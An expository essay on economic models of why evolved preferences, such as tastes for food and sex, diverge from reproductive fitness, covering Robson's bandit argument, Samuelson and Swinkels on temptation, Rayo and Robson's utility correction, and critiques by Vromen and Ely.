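# Why Evolved Preferences Differ from Reproductive Fitness: Economic Models and What They Imply for Artificial Learners

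## Fitness, utility and Nature as a designer

The economic theory of evolved preferences asks what natural selection would have made people want. Economists usually take preferences as given, write down a few axioms about consistent choice and work out what follows. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, call this "creationist" and ask instead which preferences would have displaced others over many generations. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, names Jack Hirshleifer as an early advocate of this approach, in 1977. The specialty remains small, though Cambridge University Press announced a 410-page treatment by Robson and Samuelson (2026), *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, for September 2026.

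In most of these models, fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, adjust this number for the offspring's quality. When a risk such as drought hits a whole population at once, the relevant measure is the long-run growth rate of a type, meaning all the organisms that share an inherited trait. A utility function is the scale by which an organism ranks its options. In these models, organisms inherit their utility functions from their parents and choose according to them.

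People want food, warmth, sex, prestige and a pleasant view for their own sake, and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham listed 26 kinds of simple pleasure and pain. Economists in this field use the term intermediate goods for things that matter for fitness only through their effects but that the organism wants directly. Given the definitions of fitness and utility, the obvious utility function seems to be the number of offspring. A sensible creature with that utility function would eat only to stay alive and breed, and would not value food itself. Food is a means to fitness much as money is a means to food. But while most people know that they want money for what it buys, hardly anyone experiences a meal as a means to having descendants.

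Robson compares the arrangement to Deep Blue, the chess computer. Only winning counts in chess, but no program can search every line of play to the end of the game. A program instead looks a limited number of moves ahead and scores the position by the pieces left and a rough measure of how well they stand. A programmer might set a bishop's score by using statistics from many finished games to estimate how much a bishop adds to the chance of winning, and the program then favors positions in which it has bishops.

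The models address a gap between wants and fitness that existed even in the ancestral environment, where people mostly wanted things other than reproduction, although their behaviour presumably served it. Falling birth rates are the starkest example of such a gap, since fertility fell while incomes rose. Rayo and Robson count this as evidence that people will give up expected offspring for other goods. But contraception is recent, and a preference that served reproduction well among hunter-gatherers may serve it badly now.

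### What kind of thing utility is

Robson and Robalino distinguish three senses in which economists use the word "utility", which differ in how much they assume about the brain. Representational utility is a set of numbers that an analyst assigns to options so that whatever a person picks has the highest number. These numbers need not correspond to anything in the brain. Substantive utility is a measurable quantity of neural activity that drives the choice. Hedonic utility is substantive utility that the organism also feels, as pleasure or pain.

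Their main evidence for substantive utility is an experiment published in 2014 by Stauffer, Lak and Schultz. The experimenters offered two monkeys gambles over fruit juice and found the guaranteed amount of juice that each monkey treated as equally good as each gamble. These choices gave an S-shaped utility curve for each animal, and the curve also predicted choices that had not been used to draw it. When the experimenters then gave the monkeys unexpected amounts of juice, the firing rates of their dopamine neurons followed the curve.

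The match between dopamine firing and utility is striking, but neuroscientists still disagree about whether dopamine helps an animal learn which cues lead to reward or makes it want the reward, and the match is compatible with either. The evidence for hedonic utility is thinner, as Robson and Robalino acknowledge. They cite a study in which meals raised the release of the brain's own opioids in human subjects. This happened after unpalatable meals as well as palatable ones, which makes it somewhat harder to interpret the opioids as pleasure.

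Which notions of utility a model needs depends on what it explains. Representational utility is enough for models of why organisms choose for themselves, why they value food and sex, and how patient they are, because selection acts on what an organism does. Models in which limited perception shapes utility need substantive utility. If utility only represented choices, an analyst could stretch one part of the scale and compress another without changing any choice between riskless outcomes. But if utility is a noisy signal in the brain, an organism will more easily confuse options that fall in a compressed part of the scale, so the scale's shape affects fitness. Claims about happiness also need hedonic utility. Robson built pleasure into the definition of utility in 2001; the 2025 chapter treats that step as tentative.

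### The principal and the agent

The models share a method, proposed by the game theorist Ken Binmore in 1994, that treats evolution as a principal-agent problem from economics. In such a problem, one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows things the principal does not. In the standard example, the owner of a firm sees only the profits, while the manager also knows the daily business and their own effort. The owner tries to write a contract under which the manager, acting in self-interest, does what the owner would want. In Binmore's analogy, Nature is the principal and the organism is the agent. "Nature" is shorthand for natural selection, described as if it chose the utility function that gives the highest fitness.

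Rayo and Robson set out the problem in stages. Nature first fixes a utility function, using its information about features of the world that stay constant over evolutionary time, for instance that fatty food is a vital source of energy. The organism is then born and serves as Nature's "eyes", in Binmore's phrase, by observing local circumstances such as the position and strength of its prey. It takes the action with the highest expected utility. Finally, chance settles whatever neither Nature nor the organism knew, and the action and the state of the world together determine fitness.

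The analogy is loose. An owner has to take a manager's tastes as given and use pay to motivate the manager, whereas Nature sets the organism's tastes. Nature and the organism also have no conflict of interest over information. Both would gain if the organism knew everything that Nature "knows", but Nature has no way to tell it. For this reason Rayo and Robson found no ready-made results to borrow from the economics of contracts. Biologists make a related distinction, drawn by Ernst Mayr in 1961, between proximate causes of behaviour, such as hunger, and ultimate causes, such as the advantage of eating. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* uses Binmore's idea to connect the two.

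"Nature chooses" is shorthand for the result of an undesigned process in which organisms with different inherited utility functions reproduce at different rates. In an example from Robson and Robalino, option A yields one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. Organisms that prefer A average 5/3 offspring, compared with 4/3 for those that prefer B. If the two types start in equal numbers and children inherit their parent's preference, those that prefer A outnumber the others by about 87 to 1 after twenty generations. The models solve directly for the utility function that would win, without simulating each generation.

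### When wanting only offspring would be best

Rayo and Robson show that the obvious choice, a utility function equal to fitness, is optimal in the ideal case where the organism knows everything Nature knows, plus its own circumstances. The proof takes one line, since the organism and Nature are then maximising the same thing with the same information.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, add that wanting intermediate goods, such as food, for their own sake harms an organism that judges its chances of survival correctly. In their model, an organism can accept or reject an option, such as a meal, and each choice gives it some probability of surviving long enough to reproduce. If it knows both probabilities and cares only about survival, which has a utility of 1, it eats exactly when eating improves its chances. If eating also gives it pleasure worth 0.1,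 it will take a meal from a jealous rival even when doing so cuts its chance of survival from 0.60 to 0.55. Its decisions were already correct without the pleasure, so whenever the pleasure changes one, it lowers the organism's chance of survival.

Besides knowledge, the benchmark requires that the organism can tell any two options apart, however close they are. If it can, any scale that rises with fitness ranks certain outcomes correctly, and fitness itself works as well as any other. An organism that confuses close options will make fewer or less harmful mistakes with some scales than with others.

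Rayo and Robson also consider an organism that needs no understanding. Its utility is 1 if it takes the best action for the circumstances it observes and 0 otherwise, with the right action for every circumstance built in from birth. This automaton would also do perfectly well. Human bodies work this way to a small extent, as when a cold drink is pleasant to someone who is hot. But the full list of instructions would be immense, and people clearly draw inferences and change their behaviour accordingly. Rayo and Robson suggest this is because inference takes fewer resources than an enormous list, but they admit that this explanation is speculative.

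The remaining case is an organism that lacks Nature's information and whose utility function cannot be rewritten for each local circumstance, which describes people reasonably well. Nobody is born knowing that a mate's immune system affects the health of their children, though mates with compatible immune systems do seem to smell good. Samuelson and Swinkels note that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and that mutation and selection can strengthen or weaken sexual desire far more easily than they can build a brain that knows this figure and how it varies with age and health. For such an organism, utility equal to fitness is optimal only by coincidence.

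So a model that derives any other utility function has to say which of the ideal conditions fails. The main candidates are these:

- An organism has too few offspring in a lifetime to learn from them which choices are good.
- It does not know how its actions lead to descendants, and selection cannot easily supply that knowledge.
- Its perception is too coarse to separate outcomes that lie close together.
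- Its utility scale shifts after a choice, so that, as Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue, the utility that guides a decision differs from the utility it later feels.
- It misjudges how reliable its own information is compared with other people's, an assumption that Rayo and Robson find in Larry Samuelson's 2004 model of relative consumption.

Models of patience and of shared risk, by contrast, place no limit on what the organism knows. A simple count of expected offspring is the wrong measure of fitness in these models, because fitness also depends on when the offspring are born and whether a bad year affects everyone at once.

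### Whether selection optimises at all

All of this assumes that selection arrives at the best available utility function. Ely's *Kludged* (2011) gives a reason to doubt that. A kludge is a small adaptation that compensates for a flaw in the basic design without removing it. Examples of awkward inherited design include the backward-installed retina and a spine suited to walking on four legs, both of which appear in *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, a review of Marcus's 2008 book on the mind. In Ely's model, improvements tend to be kludges, and as they accumulate, the organism's behaviour can stay below the optimum forever.

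Large mutations do not rescue the organism, which is surprising because the model allows arbitrarily large ones and they never stop occurring. In van den Akker's (2021) summary of an earlier draft, the organism grows more complex from time to time, and the new parts fit the existing arrangement as well as they can. At other times, each part may mutate independently with a small fixed probability. A patch makes sense only while the flaw it treats remains, so each added patch is another part that would have to change if the flaw were removed. The organism may therefore add parts faster than random mutation can rearrange them.

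Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, raises a simpler version of the worry. Selection proceeds by small improvements and may stop at a trait that is better than any close variant but not the best possible, whereas an agent in economic theory compares all the options and takes the best.

Samuelson and Swinkels had already offered an answer five years before Ely's paper appeared. Their model requires only easy adjustments, such as "make the agent like steak a little more". As the taste gets stronger, the organism's chance of success rises to a single peak and then falls, so small mutations will reach the peak without a leap. They assume that an option that looks better to the organism is, on average, at least as good as one that looks worse.

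I find this convincing for the strength of a taste and much less so for the brain that houses it.

Samuelson and Swinkels hold the organism's way of processing information fixed. They show that if one information-processing rule has to serve many situations, tastes for intermediate goods would survive even if selection found the best rule, but they do not show that selection would find it. Ely's result concerns how the organism processes information, and a taste for steak that makes up for poor reasoning about nutrition fits Ely's definition of a kludge rather well. One can reasonably say that the models find the best preferences for a given brain, which is a weaker claim than saying they find the best brain. Rayo and Robson concede something similar when they suggest that the use of utility functions, rather than other methods that would have worked equally well, may be a harmless accident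 of evolutionary history.

Preferences can also diverge from fitness because they serve as commitments in games. People may think twice before cheating someone who is known to enjoy revenge, so a taste for revenge can raise fitness overall even if acting on it lowers fitness. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, reviews three decades of this separate line of work. The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* describe its persistent problem of mimicry, in which an organism that displayed the taste without having it would do even better.

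## Delegating choice to the organism

An organism with built-in actions does well while circumstances stay the same. But if the best hunting ground changes every few years, selection cannot keep up, because it needs many generations to replace one inherited habit with another. An organism that wants meat and can compare hunting grounds adjusts within its own lifetime.

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, proves a version of this idea mathematically for choices between gambles with unknown odds. Statisticians call this problem a two-armed bandit, after a slot machine with two levers.

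### Two gambles with unknown odds

The organism chooses between two gambles, such as two hunting grounds, many times in its life. Each choice brings in some amount of food, c, which leads to an expected number of offspring, ψ(c). The function ψ has stayed the same for many generations, so selection has had time to build it into the organism as a utility function. The odds of the gambles are new, and the organism does not know them. It will have the most offspring if it soon settles on the gamble with the higher average ψ(c).

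A simple rule is enough for this. Vromen describes it in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, a 2003 critique of Robson's work. The organism starts by alternating between the gambles and tracks how far one is ahead of the other in total utility. Once the lead passes a preset threshold, the organism takes the leading gamble for the rest of its life.

If one gamble is better on average, its lead tends to grow. Luck can still carry the worse gamble over the threshold. A higher threshold makes this less likely, but it also lengthens the trial period, which reduces the number of offspring. If the organism makes enough choices in its lifetime, the threshold can be high and the trial can still take up only a tiny share of them. As the number of choices grows, the organism's average number of offspring per choice approaches what it would have been if the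 organism had known the better gamble from birth.

The rule involves no beliefs about probabilities. Common outcomes enter the running total more often than rare ones, so each outcome counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Economists usually assume that people judge a gamble by its expected utility, the average utility of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Robson's organism ends up choosing as if it did this, which suggests how this behavior could have evolved in animals with no concept of probability.

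The utility function must be ψ, though, not the amount of food. Suppose that ψ(c) is the square root of c, so each extra unit of food adds less than the one before. One hunting ground always yields 4 units. Another yields 10 units half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 5. An organism whose utility was the amount of food would settle on the risky ground. But the average ψ is 2 on the steady ground and about 1.58 on the risky one, so the organism would lose about a fifth of its potential offspring.

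Robson also proves the converse, that any rule that is optimal for every possible set of odds must produce the same choices as a rule that uses ψ, however it works internally. In the hunting grounds example, a rule that ranks gambles by another scale, such as the amount of food, will disagree with ψ about some pair of gambles, and an organism that meets that pair will settle on the worse one. The scale can differ from ψ only in ways that don't change how it ranks gambles, such as doubling every value.

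This converse depends heavily on covering every possible set of odds. An organism that only ever faced a few kinds of gamble could manage with a cruder scale that ranked those few correctly.

### What Nature can fix and what it must leave open

Robson and Robalino apply the same reasoning to diet. Their organism can look for each of several foods in several places, and every combination of food and place has its own probability of success. It also decides how to divide its time among the foods. Because it searches often enough for luck to average out, its intake of each food is the share of time it spends on that food multiplied by the probability of finding it in the chosen place. A function λ gives the rate at which the organism has offspring, which rises with its intake of each food.

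Suppose first that λ and all the probabilities have stayed the same for a very long time. The best place to look for each food is the one with the highest probability of success, however the organism divides its time. Given those places, there is also a best way to divide its time. Selection can settle both, so the organism can inherit the whole routine and needs no utility function.

Robson and Robalino find it more plausible that the probabilities change too quickly for selection to track, but that the organism can observe them locally. In that case, the best design gives the organism λ as its utility function and leaves it to choose the places and divide its time.

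A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Let λ be the square root of meat intake plus the square root of fruit intake, which favors a varied diet. Suppose the game and fruit have moved since the inherited routine evolved.

| Food and place | Probability of success when the routine evolved | Probability now |
|---|---|---|
| Meat on the hill | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Meat in the valley | 0.2 | 0.2 |
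| Fruit on the hill | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Fruit in the valley | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The best routine was once to hunt on the hill three-quarters of the time and gather fruit in the valley the rest, which gave a λ of about 0.89. An organism that still follows this routine now gets only 0.43. One that inherits λ instead of the routine will hunt in the valley a quarter of the time and gather fruit on the hill the rest, which brings it back to 0.89, with about twice as many offspring as the organism with the old routine.

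The organism that inherits λ does not need to understand nutrition. Robson and Robalino point out that one individual sees too little to work out that a balanced diet is healthy, whereas a taste for variety can reflect the experience of many generations of ancestors. The effect of food on reproduction has to stay stable, but the location of food can change at any rate. Robson (2002) describes the same division more generally in *Evolution and Human Nature*. Nature may impose preferences over consumption, but it may do best to let local knowledge shape beliefs and to leave the final choice flexible.

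### Why counting offspring teaches too little

In both models, the organism's utility numerically equals its expected number of offspring, but the organism responds to food. Letting it respond directly to offspring might seem simpler. It could try each hunting ground, see how many young it raised there and stay with the better one.

But a lifetime contains very few births. In a population of constant size, an asexual organism has one surviving offspring on average and a couple has two. Robson and Robalino illustrate the problem with the earlier options A and B. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3, option B does so with probability 1/3, and each otherwise yields one. An organism that does not know which is better tries each once and commits to whichever gave more offspring, choosing at random if they tie.

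The organism will see two offspring from A and one from B with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The options also tie with probability 4/9, and half of those ties lead to A, which adds 2/9. It therefore commits to A two-thirds of the time and wrongly commits to B one-third of the time.

After committing, such experimenters average 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9 offspring, or about 1.56. A type born preferring A averages 5/3, or about 1.67, which is 7% more. If the two types start in equal numbers, the type preferring A is about twice as numerous after ten generations, since (15/14)¹⁰ is 1.99, and nearly a thousand times as numerous after a hundred. Including the trial itself would widen the gap, because trying each option once yields an average of only 1.5 offspring per try.

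More trials improve the choice only slowly. An organism that tried each option three times would still choose wrongly 21% of the time, and it would have had nine offspring on average before it decided.

The inborn preference does better here because A is better in every generation. If A and B swapped places each generation, the type born preferring A would multiply by 5/3 × 4/3, or 2.22, over two generations. The experimenters would multiply by 14/9 × 14/9, or 2.42, and would take over. So inheriting a fixed choice is better than learning from offspring in a stable world, but may be worse in a changing one. A utility function for food avoids both problems. The organism inherits a preference for food, so it doesn't have to learn how food affects reproduction, which would take more than one lifetime. It can then learn from hundreds of meals which hunting ground is currently better.

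### Vromen's objections

Vromen accepts, for the sake of argument, that the best of the competing types wins, but doubts that Robson has chosen the right competitors. In Robson's model, an organism with a utility function competes with an automaton whose choices are built in. Vromen finds no evidence that such automatons ever competed with our ancestors, and thinks it "strains credulity" that repeated gambles are a good model of the problems those ancestors faced.

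The complaint about gambles seems too strong. An animal that can feed in several places with varying yields faces repeated gambles, and it is hard to see how a mobile animal could avoid them. But Robson offers no historical evidence about the competing types, and the result shows which of them would have won if they had met.

Vromen's preferred alternative comes from evolutionary psychology and from the research group around the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. On this view, people have many specialised mechanisms and simple rules of thumb. For example, people do badly on a simple logic test but considerably better when the same task involves catching someone cheating on a social agreement. Leda Cosmides took this as evidence of a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats. Such mechanisms save time and effort on recurring problems. Together they can also produce flexible behaviour, because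 different circumstances trigger different mechanisms. Desires would then be products of these mechanisms and change with experience, whereas Robson treats them as fixed.

Robson's converse applies to specialised mechanisms too, because it covers any rule and therefore any collection of rules. A collection that makes the best choice for every set of odds behaves as if it had the utility function ψ. Any other collection does worse for some odds, but this is a disadvantage overall only if our ancestors met those odds often enough for the mistakes to outweigh the effort saved. Vromen traces part of the disagreement between Robson and the evolutionary psychologists to this question. Robson stresses new problems and the evolutionary psychologists stress recurring ones, but neither side settles the question with data.

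A mind made only of specialised mechanisms also has trouble setting priorities, because finding food, finding a mate and avoiding predators all compete for the same hours. An animal that is both hungry and wary has to decide whether feeding or avoiding predators comes first. To decide well, it needs something like a common scale for the two, much as λ allows us to compare meat with fruit, though it does not need a single general reasoner.

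Vromen's objection about memory is more damaging. Robson holds that preferences evolved before high intelligence, yet the rule for choosing between gambles requires an organism to keep a running total, perhaps over a long period and while attending to other things. Vromen suggests that early ancestors would more plausibly have used a rule that needs no memory, repeating a gamble if the last result was satisfying enough and otherwise switching. An organism that follows this rule can keep switching forever. If one gamble satisfies it two-thirds of the time and the other a third of the time, it will spend only two-thirds of its time on the better gamble, however long it lives. So a utility function is not enough for success without some ability to learn, and Vromen concludes that Robson has really explained why intelligence is useful.

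The rule requires less memory than this suggests, because the organism only has to update one number after each choice, not recall past results. Great tits, a common European songbird, do something comparable. In a 1978 experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor, cited by Robson, they chose between two sources of reward with unknown probabilities of success. The birds gave up some immediate reward to gain information and came within 5% of the highest payoff theoretically possible.

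People seem able to keep such a tally without being aware of it. In a 1997 experiment by Bechara and colleagues, which Robson also describes, subjects drew cards from four decks. Two decks gave small gains and occasional moderate losses, and were profitable overall. The other two gave larger gains but occasional very large losses, and lost money overall. Healthy subjects began to favour the profitable decks before they could explain why, and by then changes in their skin conductance already indicated an unconscious bias against the losing decks. Subjects with damage to a region at the front of the brain showed no such response, and they kept choosing the losing decks even after they understood why those decks were worse. This fits the idea that people register the running total as feelings. It does not refute Vromen's point that a utility function is of little use to an organism that cannot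 learn, so utility functions and learning probably had to evolve together, at least in simple forms.

Vromen and Robson also disagree about whether a utility function takes fewer resources than built-in instructions. Robson compares a utility function with instructions that specify the better option in every pair. Ten foods make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, whereas a utility function requires only one value per food, plus the ability to compare values. Vromen replies that built-in behaviour need not work by pairs. That is true, but the obvious simpler alternative, a single ranked list of foods, is already a simple utility function. Vromen's stronger objection is that an organism with a utility function has to make comparisons afresh in each new situation, which takes effort and allows mistakes. Robson's calculation includes a fixed amount of resources for the ability to compare but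 nothing for using it.

Novelty is another problem for the cost argument. Selection can give a food its own value only after the food has been common for many generations, so it cannot do this while the food is new. If the organism's utility depends instead on lasting properties such as sweetness or fat content, an unfamiliar fruit has a value from the first bite. The gambles avoid this problem because only their odds are new.

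Vromen's last objection is that the converse establishes only representational utility. An observer could work out ψ from an optimal organism's choices, but the organism need not deliberate or have anything like ψ in its brain. An entirely genetic and unconscious learning rule could pass the same test. This objection is correct, so the claim that brains contain utilities needs separate support from neuroscience, such as Stauffer, Lak and Schultz's recordings of monkeys' dopamine neurons.

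## Valuing food and sex for their own sake

The organism that chose between two hunting grounds had no beliefs about what food does, so its utility for a meal could equal the number of offspring the meal led to. People know roughly that eating keeps them alive, though they are sometimes wrong about how much a particular meal matters. If selection also gave them a taste for food equal to its full contribution to fitness, they would count part of the benefit twice, once through the taste and once through what they already understand about food.

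Two models derive how strong an organism's taste for food and sex should be. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the organism misinterprets its evidence, and the taste partly compensates for the error. In Rayo and Robson's model, the organism interprets its evidence correctly but lacks some of it, and the taste substitutes for the missing evidence.

### A taste that corrects a judgement

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an organism that knows its chances of survival is better off without a taste for food. Now suppose it does not know them. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts a meal and q if it rejects it, and both probabilities vary between occasions. The organism sees only a possibly noisy signal of each probability and turns each signal into an estimate.

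The organism must use the same rule for both estimates, and the whole model depends on this restriction. A perfect reasoner would give an unreliable signal less weight than a reliable one, but to do that the organism would have to be born knowing which signals are reliable. For example, it would need to know that famine may come next year even after decades of plenty, while two years of changed migration are good evidence of where the herds will go next. One lifetime is too short to learn this about famine, and Samuelson and Swinkels assume that selection cannot build this knowledge into the organism.

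Let Δ be the true advantage of accepting, p − q, and let δ be the organism's estimate of it. Survival again has a utility of 1, and eating adds utility y, whatever happens afterwards. The organism therefore accepts whenever δ + y > 0. Selection can adjust y but not the rule that produces δ.

A small increase in y changes the organism's decision only when it was almost indifferent, with δ just below −y. It used to refuse on those occasions and now it accepts. This helps if accepting is, on average, truly better on those occasions, and hurts if it is worse. So y should rise while the average true advantage at the point of indifference is positive, and fall while it is negative. The best y satisfies

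E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0,

where the left side is the average true advantage over all the occasions on which the organism's estimate is −y. This is the model's first proposition.

It follows that y should be zero only if E(Δ | δ = 0) = 0, meaning that when the organism thinks accepting and rejecting are equally good, it is right on average. It can be badly wrong in other cases. For example, an organism that thinks a meal will raise its chances by 0.5, when the true figure is 0.1, loses nothing by the mistake because it would eat either way.

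So the added utility covers only what the organism doesn't understand on its own. Courtship doesn't have to be pleasurable in itself if the organism likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. Samuelson and Swinkels infer from the pleasure of sex that people are better at working out how to get sex than at calculating its benefits.

### Why the error at the margin counts

Selection favors the taste for food, y, that leads to the best choices, even if it doesn't correct the organism's average error. Suppose the true advantage of eating averages 0.1 + δ/2 when the organism's estimate is δ, and that δ is typically about 0.4. The true advantage is then typically about 0.3, so the organism overrates food. The best y is still positive, because the organism will eat at δ = 0.4 with or without a taste for food, and the taste matters when δ is slightly negative. At δ = −0.1, an organism that cared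 only about survival would refuse a meal that was worth 0.05 to it on average. The average true advantage reaches zero at δ = −0.2, so the best y is 0.2.

More generally, if the true advantage averages a + bδ, the best y is a/b. The taste is therefore stronger when the act is usually valuable (a large a) or when the organism's estimates carry little information (a small b). If b in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.1, y rises from 0.2 to 1, which equals the utility of survival. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why people cannot go without blinking for more than a few seconds, or hold back a cough at a dinner party after swallowing water the wrong way. People hardly ever have reliable information that suppressing these urges would be a good idea.

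A second example shows the size of the gain. The probability p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the organism observes it exactly. The probability q is always 1/3, but the organism's signal about q is pure noise, also equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The organism treats both signals as accurate.

The organism is indifferent when the signal about q equals p + y. Since a signal cannot exceed 1, p lies between 0 and 1 − y on these occasions and averages (1 − y)/2. At the best y, accepting and rejecting are equally good on these occasions, which requires this average to equal 1/3, so y = 1/3.

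| | No taste (y = 0) | Best taste (y = 1/3) | Organism knows q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects | 22% of occasions | 6% | 0% |
| Wrongly accepts | 6% | 17% | 0% |
| Probability of survival | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.556 |

The taste makes the organism accept bad options three times as often, but it is still beneficial because it prevents an even larger number of mistaken refusals, which would have done more harm in total. It recovers four-ninths of what the organism loses by not knowing q. No fixed bonus can recover the rest, because it can't stop a worthless signal from influencing decisions. If all survivors have equally many offspring, the improvement from 0.500 to 0.525 is enough for organisms with the taste to outnumber the others by more than a hundred to one after a hundred generations.

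Improving the rule for reading signals cannot produce the same result. Under any rule that treats both signals alike and gives higher estimates for higher signals, an organism without the taste accepts exactly when the signal about p is higher, so its probability of survival stays at 0.500. If the organism takes signals at face value, the best y for other values of q is 1 − 2q, which is zero when q is 1/2 and −1/2 when q is 3/4. A different rule would change the value of q at which the best y is zero, but Samuelson and Swinkels show that each rule has only one such value. A species that faces many kinds of situations will therefore need tastes in most of them.

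The result also holds when the signal about q is right on average, rather than too high (1/2 instead of 1/3). In another example, q is 1/4 and the noisy signal about it also averages 1/4. The organism again observes p exactly, and p also averages 1/4, but it is usually low and occasionally very high. The organism can be indifferent only when p is at most 1/2, the highest possible signal about q. This excludes the rare high values of p, and the remaining values average only about 0.18. Accepting in these cases is a mistake on average, so the best y is negative.

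### How temptation arises

Our ancestors probably made different errors in judging whether to eat food they had and whether to hunt for more. Hunters could see whether game was scarce or the route dangerous, and these conditions changed often enough to make their observations useful. The danger of skipping a meal depended on the risk of famine, which changed little over evolutionary time and which no individual could estimate well. We should therefore expect selection to give people's own judgement more weight in deciding whether to hunt than in deciding whether to eat.

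No single utility for eating steak works in every situation. If it is high, people go on hunts that they rightly think too dangerous, and if it is low, they pass up food that they should eat. Samuelson and Swinkels let selection also set a utility z for leaving a salient option alone. An option is salient if it stimulates the senses reliably enough for selection to attach a feeling to it, as a sizzling steak does but a steak in the freezer does not.

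In the numerical example, rejecting leads to survival half the time in both situations, and the organism's signal about this is unbiased but very noisy. The organism knows exactly how likely it is to survive if it accepts. That probability averages 9/16 in both situations, but it ranges from 1/8 to 1 for hunts and only from 3/8 to 3/4 for steaks at hand. An unfavourable estimate of a hunt therefore often means that the hunt really is a bad one, while an unfavourable estimate of a steak at hand more often reflects noise. The first proposition gives a best push towards accepting of 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the steak at hand. Selection can achieve both with y = 1/8 and z = −1/4, because the difference between gaining 1/8 from eating and losing 1/4 from abstaining is 3/8.

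Suppose the organism estimates that accepting would lower its chances by 0.2. It will stay home from the hunt, because 1/8 is too little to make up for 0.2, but it will eat a steak in front of it. If it estimates a drop of 0.4, it will leave the steak uneaten and feel worse by 1/4 than if there had been no steak. This is temptation in the ordinary sense. With y held at 1/8, the penalty for abstaining raises the survival rate when a steak is present from 55.5% to 56.6%.

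Economists call such preferences choice-set dependent, because the utility of one option depends on which others are available. For example, people who put the cashews back in the pantry before dinner would most like them out of sight, but if the bowl is on the table, they would rather eat the cashews than look at them. Samuelson and Swinkels treat sexual temptation the same way. A person may sensibly avoid situations that could lead to an affair and still give in when offered one, if our ancestors were better at judging social relations than the value of a particular sexual opportunity.

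Poorer information intuitively calls for a stronger push, and most of their examples fit this pattern. If the organism knows nothing useful about the steak at hand and eating is better on average, the best push is at least 1, which overrules any estimate. But the pattern doesn't always hold. In one example, the organism has relatively better information about the hunt, yet only the hunting decision needs correcting. When an option is usually bad, z may instead be positive, so that turning it down feels good. They expect temptation to be more common than this pleasure in abstaining, partly because the options within reach are usually things to consume, and they think people's judgement is weakest about consumption.

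#### Evidence from the laboratory

If an option can lower utility even when it isn't chosen, people should sometimes pay to remove a temptation they expect to resist. Someone who is merely impatient has no reason to do this. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, tested for this by giving subjects a tedious paid task during which they could give up some of their earnings to read a sensational personal story. Before the task, subjects ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, a free choice, and the story for certain. Between 23% and 36% of them, depending on how strictly the answers are classified, ranked no access first and the free choice second. Nearly all of these subjects expected to resist. A random draw gave some of them the free choice anyway, and only one read the story, compared with over 20% of the other subjects. Only 2.5% of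 all subjects gave rankings that fit the standard models, in which people remove an option only because they expect to give in to it.

These results fit a utility with a negative z well, but they don't explain where that utility comes from. They also concern curiosity about a stranger's story, which is quite different from a desire for steak.

Salience has also been tested directly. In *Pavlovian Processes in Consumer Choice* (2010), subjects bid 40 to 61% more for items placed in front of them than for the same items shown as text or pictures. According to Caltech, where the experimenters worked, a plexiglass barrier between the subject and the item brought bids back down to the level for pictures. The item was still visible through the barrier, so reach seems to matter more than sight, which fits the contrast between food at hand and food still to be obtained. However, the effect was just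 as large for trinkets from the university bookstore. If it comes from a feeling that selection attached to food, where judgement about famine was poor, that feeling must have spread to other goods.

Later work found smaller effects. A 2021 review, *How Digital Food Affects Our Analog Lives*, cites a study in which people would pay only 6% more for real food than for food in images, and a meta-analysis of 3,300 participants in which pictures affected later eating as much as real food did. In *The Presence of Real Food Usurps Hypothetical Health Value Judgment*, however, the choices of lean and overweight participants differed only when they stood at a buffet of real food. Physical presence matters in some settings, but the size of its effect is unsettled. None of these experiments compares goods our ancestors could judge accurately with goods they judged poorly, which would come closest to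 testing the theory.

### When Nature and the individual each know something

Rayo and Robson drop the assumption that the organism misinterprets its evidence. In their model, fitness depends on an action x and on a state of the world. Nature's lasting information about the state is s, and the individual's local information is t. The outcome depends on whether the individual also knows s and whether its utility function can vary with t, which gives four scenarios.

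| | Utility can vary with t | Utility cannot vary with t |
|---|---|---|
| Individual knows s | I. Fitness itself works as utility, and so does a reward for the one right action | II. Fitness itself works as utility |
| Individual does not know s | III. A reward for the one right action works | IV. Fitness plus a correction works |

The fourth scenario is the one that Rayo and Robson think describes people best. Their theorem is that even here, under certain conditions, Nature can get the individual to act exactly as it would if it knew both s and t. A utility function that does this is

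U = fitness + α(x, s).

The correction α depends on the action and on Nature's information but not on t, so selection can set it before the individual is born.

#### A worked case

Let x be the amount of fat that a person eats, on an arbitrary scale. The ideal amount varies with circumstances, and fitness falls with the square of the distance from it. Nature's estimate of the ideal, based on experience over many generations, is s = 10. The individual's estimate, based on their own observations, is t = 6. Both estimates are noisy, but the errors in Nature's have a third of the variance. Someone who had both estimates would therefore give Nature's a weight of 3/4 and choose x = 9.

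The individual has only the 6. If it cared about fitness alone it would choose 6, which lowers expected fitness by 9 compared with the best choice, since (9 − 6)² = 9. Suppose instead that it has the utility function

U = fitness − 3(x − 10)².

The individual chooses x to minimise (x − 6)² + 3(x − 10)². The first term reflects fitness as the individual judges it from its own observation, and the second is a taste for eating an amount close to 10. The minimum is at x = 9, which makes the best use of both figures. The individual likes fat more than its own beliefs about health can justify, without ever learning that 10 was best for its ancestors.

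The same taste works for other observations. If the individual observes 12, it chooses 10.5, again three-quarters of the way to 10. The multiplier of 3 is the ratio of the two precisions. If Nature's information were worthless, the multiplier would be zero and the individual would maximise fitness as it saw it. As Nature's information approaches perfection, the multiplier grows without limit and the individual's own information stops affecting its choice.

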